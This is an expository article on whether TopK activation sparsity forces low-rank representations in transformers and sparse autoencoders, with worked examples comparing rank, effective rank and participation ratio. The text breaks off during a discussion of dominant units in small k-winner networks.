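# TopK activation sparsity and the rank of transformer representations

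## TopK activations, rank and the claim that links them

A TopK activation function keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the others to zero. Researchers use it in neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models, because it guarantees that only a few units are active for any one input. That makes the units easier to interpret and can save computation. Some people conclude that a transformer trained this way must hold its representations in a space of few dimensions, since only k units are active at a time. Whether that follows depends partly on how dimensions are counted, because the usual measures can give very different values for the same data.

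### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096.

A standard layer has an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, each producing a short vector for every token. For each token, the layer joins these vectors end to end into one vector of length d and multiplies it by a learned d × d matrix. The layer then adds the product, called the attention output, to the residual stream.

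The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, the hidden layer, whose entries people call neurons or units. It then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second matrix maps the result back to d numbers, the MLP output. Many recent models use a gated version, written out in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), in which the hidden layer is the entry-by-entry product of two vectors, only one of which has passed through the nonlinearity. In such a model, one has to choose which vector to call "the neuron activations".

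### What TopK does and where it can sit

With k = 2, TopK maps (0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9, −1.8) to (0, 2.1, 0, 1.5, 0, 0). This output is k-sparse, meaning it has at most k nonzero entries, and its support, the set of positions where it is nonzero, is {2, 4}. The AbsTopK variant ranks entries by absolute value, so it would keep 2.1 and −1.8. Most implementations combine TopK with a ReLU, so the guarantee is "at most k" rather than "exactly k" because fewer than k entries survive when fewer than k are positive.

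The most common home for TopK is outside the model altogether. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers fit to the activations of a model that has already finished training. Given an activation vector x, the TopK SAE of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, computes

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b,

where E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and z has many more entries than x. The entries of z are the SAE's latents. Training adjusts E, D and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a sum of at most k columns of D.

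The model's weights stay fixed while an SAE is fitted to its activations, so the SAE can't change the model's representations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an exception, a method that adjusts the model to suit an SAE. The rebuilt activations x̂ differ from the model's activations x, so measuring the rank of x̂ is no substitute for measuring the rank of x. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

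A model can also be trained with TopK in its MLP hidden layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this in a small five-layer model with d = 256, whose MLP computes V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)). The hidden layer is k-sparse, but the MLP output is not, because it is a weighted sum of at most k columns of V_out and a typical column has no zeros. The layer then adds this output to the residual stream, which already contains the earlier layers' outputs.

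Other designs apply top-k sparsity to attention as well as the MLP. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses AbsTopK in both parts of models whose weights are also mostly zero. To improve efficiency, *Spark Transformer* (2025) applies top-k to the MLP's hidden values and to the attention scores. It estimates the cut-off by fitting a statistical distribution to the values instead of sorting them, so it keeps approximately k values rather than exactly k. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps the top 32, 64 or 128 MLP neurons in models already trained without such a limit. This tests how much a model can do with few neurons, but not how TopK affects a model trained with it.

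The most demanding place to apply TopK is the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained transformers this way with hidden states of 1,024 or 2,048 entries and k = 64, leaving only the last two layers dense. They phased the sparsity in over the first 20% of training steps because this improved convergence. If any placement of TopK pushes transformers towards low-dimensional representations, one would expect this one to, since no dense residual stream runs alongside the sparse layers.

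### From k-sparse autoencoders to TopK SAEs

TopK is much older than its use on language models. It goes back at least to a 1988 paper by Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, under the name "k-winners-take-all". Current SAEs descend directly from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), in which Makhzani and Frey trained autoencoders on small images, including the MNIST handwritten digits. TopK was the only nonlinearity in their network, so everything it computed after selecting the k largest hidden units was linear.

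Makhzani and Frey also found that when k was small from the start (15, on MNIST), the network assigned hidden units to groups of training images in the first few epochs, much as a clustering algorithm would. The units selected early kept being selected and kept learning, while the others received no gradient and became what they called dead units. They addressed this by starting at k = 100 and lowering it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. A unit that never fires adds nothing to the rank of a layer's activations, so if only 30 of a layer's 1,000 units ever fire, the rank is at most 30, whatever k is.

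Six years later, *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019), by Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman, applied the idea to ordinary classifiers instead of autoencoders. Their k-winners layer tracks how often each unit wins and boosts rarely winning units when it chooses the next winners. The boost affects only which units win, and the winners pass on their unboosted values.

In a 2024 preprint, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI then applied TopK to SAEs on language models. Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalizing the size of the latents, which also shrank latents that should have been large. TopK removed the need for the penalty and let the researchers set the number of active latents directly. Without countermeasures, however, up to 90% of latents were dead, meaning they never fired over 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose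 of the decoder and adding a loss term that reactivates dead latents.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a model, records the activation vector at the same place in the model for each input, and stacks the vectors as the rows of an n × d matrix. The span of the vectors is the smallest linear subspace that contains them all, and the rank of the matrix is the dimension of that span.

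Exact rank is nearly useless for real activations because a direction with a variance of one millionth counts as much as the direction with the most variance. A little noise is therefore enough to bring almost any layer to full rank. The usual alternative starts from the covariance spectrum, which is the list of eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the activations' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The activation matrix is centred by subtracting the mean vector from every row, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are then proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so they give the same information.

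The simplest summary is the variance-threshold dimension, the number of leading directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2022) uses thresholds of 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the last of which gives the rank.

Two soft counts avoid the arbitrary threshold. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares that add up to one, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

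pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The result lies between 1 and the true rank. It equals 1 only if a single direction carries everything, and it equals the rank only if all the nonzero singular values are the same. The participation ratio works from the eigenvalues:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the rank are both D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one more tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to D + 1 but barely changes the participation ratio.

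The effective rank and the participation ratio can differ substantially for the same covariance matrix. If the eigenvalues are 16, 4, 1 and 1, the singular values are in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1 : 1. Their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1.75 × log 2 and the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.36. The participation ratio is 22² / (256 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 484/274, or about 1.77.

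Most of the gap arises because eigenvalues are squared singular values, so the participation ratio gives much more weight to the dominant directions. Applying the entropy formula to the eigenvalues gives about 2.28, which is still above the participation ratio. That ordering always holds when both are computed from the same eigenvalues, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows. Some papers compute the entropy version from eigenvalues, and *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) lists several more formulas called effective rank. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which spectrum was used. Below, "effective rank" means the singular-value version.

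### Centring and sample size

Subtracting the mean matters because units that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so their average is well above zero. Without the subtraction, the mean counts as a direction of variation, often the largest one. If the data above have a mean vector of length 10, perpendicular to the four directions in which they vary, leaving it in adds an eigenvalue of 100.

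| Measure | Mean removed (16, 4, 1, 1) | Mean left in (100, 16, 4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 5 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 3.41 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 2 | 2 |
| Directions for 95% of variance | 3 | 2 |
| Directions for 99% of variance | 4 | 4 |

The rank and the effective rank go up, and the participation ratio goes down. So two studies of the same layer can get different results, in either direction, just because one centred its data and the other didn't. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, centre their data before computing effective rank. Abbasi and colleagues describe squaring the singular values of the activation matrix itself, which leaves the mean in.

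Sample size matters because n vectors cannot span more than n dimensions. The soft counts suffer from the same limit well before it binds. Chun and colleagues show that, for large samples and under some regularity assumptions, the participation ratio computed in the ordinary way behaves like this:

1/(measured value) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value),

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of units recorded. If the recording covers every unit in the layer, the 1/Q term drops out. A layer with a true participation ratio of 200 would then measure about 141 on 483 inputs and about 39 on 48 inputs. The bias always runs towards fewer dimensions, which is an unfortunate direction for anybody testing whether a representation is low-dimensional.

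Chun and colleagues saw the effect in a Llama 3 model with 4,096-dimensional layers, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, though it still got the rise and fall across layers about right. Their corrected estimator, which averages only over products of distinct inputs and distinct units, stayed nearly constant as the sample shrank. The other solution is to use more data, as Wang and colleagues did when they collected 10 million vectors for each kind of activation and checked that this was enough for stable spectra.

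### Local rank

The global measures so far describe a whole set of activation vectors at once, whereas local rank describes the neighbourhood of one input. It is the rank of the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the layer's values with respect to the input) at that input, which is the number of independent directions in which the layer's values can move when the input changes slightly. Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, average local rank over the data, and in practice count only singular values above a small threshold. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) equivalently defines this average as the expected dimension of the surface that the layer's values trace out.

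Local and global rank can be very different. A helix has local rank 1, since at any point one can only move forwards or backwards along it, but its points span all three dimensions. TopK produces a similar gap. If a small change in the input doesn't change which k units TopK keeps, only those units' activations can vary, so the local rank just after the TopK is at most k. The vectors from many inputs can together span more than k dimensions, because TopK keeps different units for different inputs. Low local rank isn't specific to TopK, since Patel and Shwartz Ziv found that local rank fell late in training in small networks without TopK.

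### Three strengths of the claim

With these terms in place, the link between TopK and low dimension turns out to be three claims of quite different strength.

- (a) For each input, at most k units are active.
- (b) All inputs must therefore lie in one low-dimensional subspace.
- (c) Training with TopK tends to produce such a subspace, even if nothing forces it.

Claim (a) is true by construction, but only of the vector that the TopK outputs. It does not carry over to the MLP output or to the residual stream it is added to, and an approximate top-k like that of *Spark Transformer* satisfies it only approximately.

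Claim (b) is appealing because it is easy to confuse each input lying in some small subspace with all inputs lying in the same one. Every k-sparse vector lies in the k-dimensional subspace given by its support, but different inputs can have different supports, so together they may not fit in a small subspace. Abbasi and colleagues, who argue for a link between sparsity and low rank, concede that even vectors with a single nonzero entry can span the full space. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) gives a simple counterexample, the identity matrix, which is almost all zeros and has full rank.

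Claim (c) is about what training does, so no counterexample from linear algebra can settle it. Abbasi and colleagues make the clearest case for it, using networks with two 512-unit hidden layers trained on MNIST. Their explanation, which Makhzani and Frey's dead units would also suggest, is that a small set of units is among the top k for a large share of inputs, so the activations lie mostly in the few dimensions those units provide. Ahmad and Scheinkman had treated that dominance as a fault and added boosting to correct it, but Abbasi and colleagues wanted it because their method for learning tasks in sequence needs each task to use as few dimensions as possible.

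There is also evidence that sparsity and low rank need not go together in a trained network. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* compares the activations before and after the fourth block of a ResNet image classifier. Before the block, they were 39% sparse and needed more than 1,000 singular values to explain 99% of the variance. After it, they were only 5% sparse, and about 10 singular values explained nearly all the variance. That network had no TopK, and its activations were much less sparse than those of a layer that keeps 64 values out of 1,024, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a general link between sparsity and low rank than against claim (c). The dominant-unit explanation is easier to test. If it is right, a TopK layer with low rank should also have very uneven firing frequencies (the fraction of inputs on which each unit is nonzero), and boosting or anything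 else that evens them out should bring the rank back up.

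## How many dimensions k-sparse vectors can span

The mistake in claim (b) is to assume that because each vector lies in a k-dimensional subspace, all the vectors lie in the same one. Suppose a layer has three units, k = 2, and three inputs produce the vectors (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each vector lies in a different plane where one coordinate is zero. Together they span the whole three-dimensional space, so no single plane through the origin contains all three.

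### One subspace for each support

A layer with m units has "m choose k" possible supports of size k, each with its own k-dimensional subspace. The k-sparse vectors fill the union of these subspaces. For m = 1,024 and k = 64, which Takahashi and colleagues used for some of their TopK language models, there are about 5 × 10¹⁰² subspaces. This description of sparse vectors comes from compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, and *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces* (2009) counts the subspaces in the same way.

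A union of subspaces is usually not a subspace. *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) gives the example of a union of lines, which contains every multiple of each line's vector but not the sums of vectors from different lines. Likewise, if two 64-sparse vectors have supports that don't overlap, their sum has 128 nonzero entries and so isn't 64-sparse. The span has to contain all such sums, and the sums of those sums, so it can grow to the full m dimensions. Duarte and Eldar (2011), in *Structured Compressed Sensing*, review how engineers use unions of subspaces to sample signals at reduced rates. Much of the difficulty in that field comes from not knowing a signal's support in advance, and it would disappear if one k-dimensional subspace held every signal.

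With k = 1, the subspaces are the m coordinate axes, and the rank of the activations equals the number of units that ever fire. If every unit fires on at least one input, the rank is m, as Abbasi and colleagues conceded.

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sensible training objective can produce such codes. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar feature vectors to two altered versions of the same input, and dissimilar ones to unrelated inputs. The paper's variant also keeps every feature zero or positive by putting a ReLU on the output. The proof assumes that the data fall into C latent classes, that the two members of each matching pair come independently from the same class, and that the network has C output features.

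Suppose every input belongs to exactly one of C classes, and let P(c) be the share of inputs in class c. An optimal feature vector φ is then zero except at the position of the input's class, where it equals 1/√P(c). The average square of the feature at position c is P(c) × 1/P(c) = 1. The average product of two different features is 0, because they are never both nonzero. So the second-moment matrix, the average of φφᵀ over inputs, is the C × C identity. The optimal features are therefore 1-sparse and use all C dimensions equally, which is their Theorem 4. (The theorem as printed has a 1 in the nonzero position, but the second-moment matrix is the identity only with the 1/√P(c) scaling, which appears in the proof.) Subtracting the mean removes one dimension and leaves C − 1 equal eigenvalues.

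The high rank here comes from the number of classes, and again not from the sparsity. The ordinary contrastive loss depends only on dot products between feature vectors, so rotating all the features together doesn't change it. A rotated copy of φ is generally dense but has the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same rank, effective rank and participation ratio. Sparsity depends on the choice of axes and these measures don't, which is a good general reason to doubt that either determines the other.

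Wang, Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of features in trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 image model for 200 epochs with each loss, using the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset as the latent classes. The eigenvalues of the non-negative features fell off sharply only after the tenth, but those of the dense features became small before the tenth. So the sparser features spread over slightly more dimensions, the opposite of what claim (b) would predict. This is weak evidence about transformers, though, because the sparsity came from a ReLU rather than a TopK and ten classes leave little room for a difference.

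### How many inputs it takes

A layer needs at least m inputs to fill m dimensions. If the supports are random and k is somewhat larger than log m, m inputs are almost always enough when m is large. In *Singularity of sparse random matrices*, Ferber, Kwan and Sauermann (2020) consider an m × m matrix in which each row has exactly k ones in random positions and zeros elsewhere. Each row corresponds to the output of a TopK layer whose active units are random and all have value 1. They prove that, for any fixed ε > 0, the probability of full rank tends to 1 as m grows if k and m − k are both at least (1 + ε) log m. If k is at most (1 − ε) log m, it tends to 0.

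The main step of the proof shows that the last row almost certainly lies outside the span of the other m − 1 rows. Some nonzero vector x is always perpendicular to those m − 1 rows, and Ferber and colleagues show that its entries are very unlikely to be nearly all the same. The dot product of the last row with x is the sum of k randomly chosen entries of x. When the entries of x differ enough, this sum is unlikely to be exactly zero, and if it isn't zero, the last row is outside the span.

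The natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 6.9, so k = 64 is more than nine times the threshold. The theorem is about the limit of large m and doesn't give a probability for m = 1,024, but the margin is wide. If the matrix of ones and zeros has full rank, replacing its ones with active values drawn independently from a continuous distribution keeps the rank full with probability 1.

The threshold is at log m because of units that never fire. Each unit fires on a given input with probability k/m, so it is silent on all m inputs with probability (1 − k/m)ᵐ, or roughly e⁻ᵏ. The expected number of silent units is about m × e⁻ᵏ, which drops below one when k passes log m. For m = 1,024, the exact expected number is about 19 at k = 4 and about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ at k = 64. *Least singular values of shifted sparse random combinatorial matrices* (Li, Litvak and Yu, 2026) proves that a column of zeros, which corresponds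 to a silent unit, appears with probability close to 1 when k is below the threshold. These units would fire if the sample had more inputs, unlike units killed by training, which stay silent however many inputs one collects.

A full-rank matrix can still have directions that carry almost no variation. Li and colleagues give a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the same random matrices, which corresponds to the weakest direction. The bound shrinks as a power of 1/m, and they guarantee that the power is below 9 only when k exceeds (log m)². This rules out a direction with no variation, but it is far too weak to show that every direction matters. The soft counts also depend on all the singular values.

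### The spectrum when every unit fires equally often

For random supports one can work out the whole spectrum by hand. Suppose that each input activates k of the m units, that all supports are equally likely, and that every active value equals 1. A given unit is active with probability p = k/m, and two given units are both active with probability

q = k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

The second-moment matrix, computed without subtracting the mean, therefore has p on the diagonal and q everywhere else. Subtracting the mean takes p² off every entry, so the covariance matrix has p − p² on the diagonal and q − p² everywhere else.

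A matrix with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else has only two distinct eigenvalues. One belongs to the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1), and the other to the m − 1 directions perpendicular to it. For m = 1,024 and k = 64, p is 0.0625 and q is about 0.00385, which gives:

| Direction | Mean left in | Mean removed |
|---|---|---|
| All-ones direction | k²/m = 4 | 0 |
| Each of the other 1,023 directions | p − q ≈ 0.0587 | p − q ≈ 0.0587 |

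With the mean removed, 1,023 eigenvalues are equal and one is zero, so the rank, the effective rank and the participation ratio are all 1,023, even though k = 64. The zero eigenvalue results from a fixed sum rather than from sparsity. The entries of every vector add up to exactly 64, so there is no variance along the all-ones direction. If the active values vary independently, their sum also varies, and the rank rises to 1,024.

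The measures disagree badly if one leaves the mean in. The participation ratio is

64² / (4² + 1,023 × 0.0587²) ≈ 4,096 / 19.5 ≈ 210.

Up to a common factor, the singular values are 2 for the all-ones direction and about 0.242 for each of the others. They add up to about 249.8, so the all-ones direction has 0.8% of the total and each of the others has slightly less than 0.1%. The entropy of these shares is about 6.92, so the effective rank is about 1,014.

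The mean vector causes the whole gap. It is 1/16 in every position, so it points along the all-ones direction and makes that direction's eigenvalue 68 times as large as any other. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so this one direction contributes 16 of the 19.5 in the denominator. The effective rank uses their square roots, so the all-ones direction counts only about eight times as much as each of the 1,023 others.

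Without centring, the participation ratio is also always below (m/k)², a ceiling that depends on the fraction of units that fire and not on the layer's width. This is because the eigenvalues sum to k and the all-ones direction alone contributes (k²/m)² to the denominator. If one sixteenth of the units fire on each input with equal values, the participation ratio stays below 256 even in a layer with a million units. A researcher who skipped the centring could easily mistake a value like 210 for evidence that TopK had confined the layer to few dimensions, when the layer was using every dimension it could.

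Using too few inputs would have a similar effect. By the sample-size formula of Chun and colleagues, a participation ratio computed from only 1,024 inputs would be about 512 instead of 1,023, even with proper centring.

### What brings the count down

Real networks don't choose supports at random, and the soft counts fall when a layer uses some units much more than others. Suppose that unit i fires on a fraction pᵢ of inputs. If exactly k units fire each time, these fractions add up to k. Suppose also that the active values have mean zero and equal variance, and are independent of one another and of the support. The average product of two different units' activations is then zero, so the covariance matrix is diagonal, and the i-th entry is proportional to pᵢ. This gives

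participation ratio = k² / Σ pᵢ².

If all 1,024 units fire equally often, each pᵢ is 1/16, the sum of squares is 4, and the participation ratio is 1,024. Since no pᵢ can exceed 1, the sum of squares is at most k, and the participation ratio is at least k. It equals k only if TopK selects the same k units for every input, so under these assumptions the argument for claim (b) gives the right answer only in that case.

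A case in between shows how quickly a few dominant units can pull the number down. Let 32 units fire on every input, and let the other 32 places go evenly to the remaining 992 units, each of which then fires on about 3.2% of inputs. The sum of squares is

32 × 1² + 992 × (32/992)² ≈ 33.03,

and the participation ratio is 4,096 / 33.03 = 124. Every unit still fires on some inputs and the exact rank is still 1,024. The effective rank is about 901. Half of the total variance lies in the 32 dominant units, and the participation ratio reflects that strongly, while the effective rank gives more weight to the long tail of small directions.

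Dead units can also produce the same participation ratio. If 900 of the 1,024 units never fire and the other 124 fire equally often, the participation ratio is again 124, but now the effective rank and the exact rank are 124 too. Removing the 900 dead units would change nothing, whereas in the previous example 992 units each contribute a little. The participation ratio alone can't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to report an exact or effective rank next to it, along with the firing frequencies.

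The formula doesn't depend on which units fire together because of the zero-mean assumption. AbsTopK can satisfy this assumption because it keeps large negative values. A TopK followed by a ReLU can't, because its active values are all positive, so it matters which units fire together. For example, the 1,024 units could form 16 fixed groups of 64, with each input activating one whole group and all groups equally common. Each unit would then fire on one sixteenth of inputs, just as with random supports. But if every active value is 1, the layer can produce only 16 different vectors, which span 15 dimensions after centring.

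Variation in the active values restores the exact rank but not the participation ratio. If the values within a group vary independently, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the rank returns to 1,024. But the 15 directions that separate the groups have eigenvalues of about 4.06, while the other 1,009 have eigenvalues of 0.0625. The participation ratio is about 61, which is lower than k, and the effective rank is about 904. With random supports and the same distribution of values, both measures would be about 1,024.

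All the figures in this table are for m = 1,024 and k = 64, with the mean removed:

| Which units fire | Active values | Rank | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 64 | Mean 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 32 always, 32 more from the other 992 | Mean 0 | 1,024 | 901 | 124 |
| A random 64 out of 124 (900 dead) | Mean 0 | 124 | 124 | 124 |
| The same 64 every time | Mean 0 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
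| One of 16 fixed groups | Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1,024 | 904 | 61 |
| One of 16 fixed groups | All equal to 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The test of the dominant-unit explanation looks for uneven firing frequencies, but units in the grouped layers fire equally often, so boosting would have nothing to correct. A researcher who finds a low dimension count in a TopK layer therefore has to check which units fire together as well as how often each one fires. Skewed firing is better documented than grouped firing, since several research teams have seen it in small networks trained with k-winner activations.

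In the table, the same k is compatible with anything from 15 to 1,024 dimensions, so k alone is a poor guide to the rank. The table does not show how likely training is to produce each pattern.

### TopK can raise the rank

TopK can also raise the rank. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a circle, x = (cos θ, sin θ), and the hidden layer has eight units whose weight vectors point in directions 45° apart. Before the TopK, each unit's value is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's direction. All eight values are linear functions of cos θ and sin θ, so the hidden vectors span two dimensions.

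TopK with k = 1 keeps only the unit whose direction is closest to the input, with a value between cos 22.5° ≈ 0.92 and 1. As the input goes around the circle, each of the eight units is active on its own 45° arc. The output therefore consists of eight short line segments, one on each coordinate axis, which together span all eight dimensions. After centring, the participation ratio is 7.0 instead of 8 because the active unit's value hardly varies, which leaves very little variance along the all-ones direction.

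In this example, the sparser the layer, the more dimensions it uses:

| k | What survives | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nearest unit | 7.0 |
| 2 | The two nearest units | 4.6 |
| 4 | All units with positive values, as with a ReLU | 2.7 |
| 8 | Everything | 2.0 |

With a smaller k, each unit responds to a narrower arc and overlaps less with its neighbours, so the units vary more independently. Sparse autoencoders can do something similar when many latents cover one low-dimensional feature. A linear layer can't do this, since multiplying by a matrix never raises the rank. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, 2026) describes nonlinear activations in general in similar terms, with a ReLU selecting among directions and so taking a representation from a single subspace to a union of subspaces. The paper's framework is a set of geometric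 postulates, so it doesn't measure how far any particular trained network does this.

In the circle example, the rank has a lot of room to grow because the hidden vectors start out in only two dimensions. TopK can also reduce the rank. If the hidden vectors vary in all 1,024 dimensions but the same 64 units always have the largest values, TopK sets the other 960 to zero and the rank drops to 64.

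As in the circle example, TopK can increase the number of dimensions in which a transformer's MLP activations vary, because the hidden layer is usually wider than the residual stream it reads from. With a 256-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 hidden units, the hidden vectors vary in at most 256 dimensions before TopK and can vary in up to 1,024 after it.

The output matrix then maps the result back to the model's width d, so the MLP output can't have a rank above d. In the circle example, one needs at least eight output dimensions to keep all eight directions, and an output matrix that maps back to two dimensions brings the rank back to two. But this limit is d, and it applies to any MLP, sparse or dense. For random supports and an output matrix with independent random entries, the participation ratio of the MLP output is approximately

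d / (1 + d/m),

which is about 205 for d = 256 and m = 1,024. With k = 64, that is more than three times k and not far below the maximum of 256.

Sparse vectors can be compressed into fewer dimensions in this way without losing information, which may be part of why sparsity and low dimension seem so closely related. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. A nonlinear method can recover which concepts are active and how strongly from about 920 dimensions, while a linear readout would need about 20,000. Both numbers are rough, because they seem to come from scaling formulas with the constants set to one (100 × ln 10,000 is about 921).

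In this sense sparse vectors are compressible. The compression works because a suitable matrix maps different sparse vectors to different points, even though there are many more concepts than dimensions. But the original vectors can still span all million dimensions, and the compressed ones can span all 920, which is more than nine times k.

### Few directions at each input

TopK makes representations low-dimensional only in the sense that, at any one input, the local rank just after the TopK is at most k. If W is the matrix that produces the hidden values from x, the Jacobian just after the TopK is W with all but k of its rows set to zero. Multiplying by the output matrix can't raise its rank.

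The next input can have a different support, which selects different rows of W. With random supports and k = 64 out of m = 1,024 units, two inputs share on average k²/m = 4 active units. The local rank is at most 64 at both inputs, but almost all of the units that can vary near one are inactive near the other. In the circle example with k = 1, the local rank after the TopK is 1 everywhere except at the eight points where the active unit changes, while the outputs together span eight dimensions.

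Even the local bound of k does not generally hold when a layer adds its MLP output to the residual stream. Such a layer computes x + V · TopK(Wx), where V is the output matrix. Its Jacobian is the identity plus a matrix of rank at most k, so its rank is at least d − k. For d = 4,096 and k = 64, small changes to the input can therefore move the output in at least 4,032 independent directions. The bound of k does apply to the whole vector when TopK acts on the hidden state itself, as in the models of Takahashi and colleagues.

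Researchers have so far proved results about local rank only for ReLU networks without TopK. Patel and Shwartz Ziv measure local rank on the values before each layer's nonlinearity, so in a stack of TopK layers without residual connections, one layer's TopK would limit the next layer's local rank to at most k.

They prove that a low local rank can result from small weights. Consider the network with the smallest total weight norm that still classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin. If some network with bounded weights can also do this, then the smallest-norm network has at least one layer l with a low local rank. For very deep networks, the number of singular values of the layer's Jacobian above a threshold ε is on average at most about

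2‖W_l‖² / ε²,

where ‖W_l‖ is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix. The obvious bound has the sum of all the squared singular values of W_l in the numerator, which is typically much larger. They prove a similar bound for regression. Both results apply only to the exact optimum and promise only one such layer, and ordinary training needn't reach that optimum.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* relates local rank to how a ReLU network divides its input space. The network is linear within each region that shares a pattern of active and inactive units. The paper defines local complexity as the average density of the boundaries between these regions near the data, after adding a little random noise to the network's biases. It proves that local rank and local complexity bound each other. If local rank is low in every layer, there can't be many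 boundaries near the data, and if there are few boundaries, the approximate local ranks must be low. The constants depend on the amount of noise, the threshold ε and the largest gradient of any unit. In a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on Gaussian data, both quantities dropped sharply together late in training, though their behaviour on other datasets was less simple.

The proof of this result assumes a continuous activation function. TopK isn't continuous, so the proof doesn't cover it, even if we count changes of support as boundaries. When the winner changes in the circle example, one unit drops from about 0.92 to 0 and its neighbour jumps from 0 to about 0.92. Adding more evenly spaced directions to the circle increases the number of boundaries without limit, but the local rank stays at 1. So a TopK layer can have a low local rank and many boundaries while its outputs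 span as many dimensions as it has units.

The weight-norm result matters more for claim (c), that training with TopK tends to produce a low-dimensional subspace. It shows that a preference for small weights can produce a low local rank without any sparsity constraint. To tell whether TopK caused a network's low-dimensional activations, one therefore has to compare it with a dense network trained in the same way.

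## Small networks trained with k-winner activations

Abbasi and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale. Their result is the most direct experimental support for claim (c), that training with TopK tends to produce a low-dimensional subspace. They trained three perceptrons to classify MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 512 units. One was dense, with ordinary ReLU units, and the other two used k-winner activations (the older name for TopK) with k = 8 and k = 32. They then ran the images through each network and counted the leading directions needed to capture 90%, 95%, 99% and 100% of the variance in each hidden layer.

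The k-winner networks needed fewer directions than the dense one in both layers and at every threshold, without a major loss of accuracy. Abbasi and colleagues published the counts only in a chart, so the ordering is clear but the size of the gap is hard to measure.

The sample is large enough, because MNIST has 60,000 training images and the layers have only 512 units. Leaving the mean in could matter more. For example, if k = 32, the same 28 units might fire on every image while the other four are chosen at random for each image from the remaining 484. If every active unit has value 1, it takes 95 directions to reach 90% of the total with the mean left in and 435 with it removed, because the 28 constant units then no longer count as variation. So a layer with a few dominant units can look much lower-dimensional than it is when the mean is left in. Dense ReLU layers have large means too,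 and the ordering might well stay the same after centring, but the gap could shrink or grow.

This problem barely affects the 100% threshold, since the mean adds at most one direction, yet the k-winner networks had the lower count there as well. A unit that fires on even a few images will normally add a direction, so dominant units can't reduce the count at 100% if all the others still fire occasionally. The most likely explanation is that some units never fired, although rounding can also make the computed running total reach 100% early. Firing frequencies would show which explanation is correct, but Abbasi and colleagues don't report them alongside the dimension counts.

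### How a few units come to win

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the low dimension to a few dominant units. The dominance starts by chance, because random initial weights make some units produce large values for many images. TopK selects those units, and they tend to be selected again because only the selected units learn, as in Makhzani and Frey's autoencoders.

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, explain the same problem geometrically. Only some of the randomly initialised units start out close enough to the data to be among the top k, and the rest never fire.

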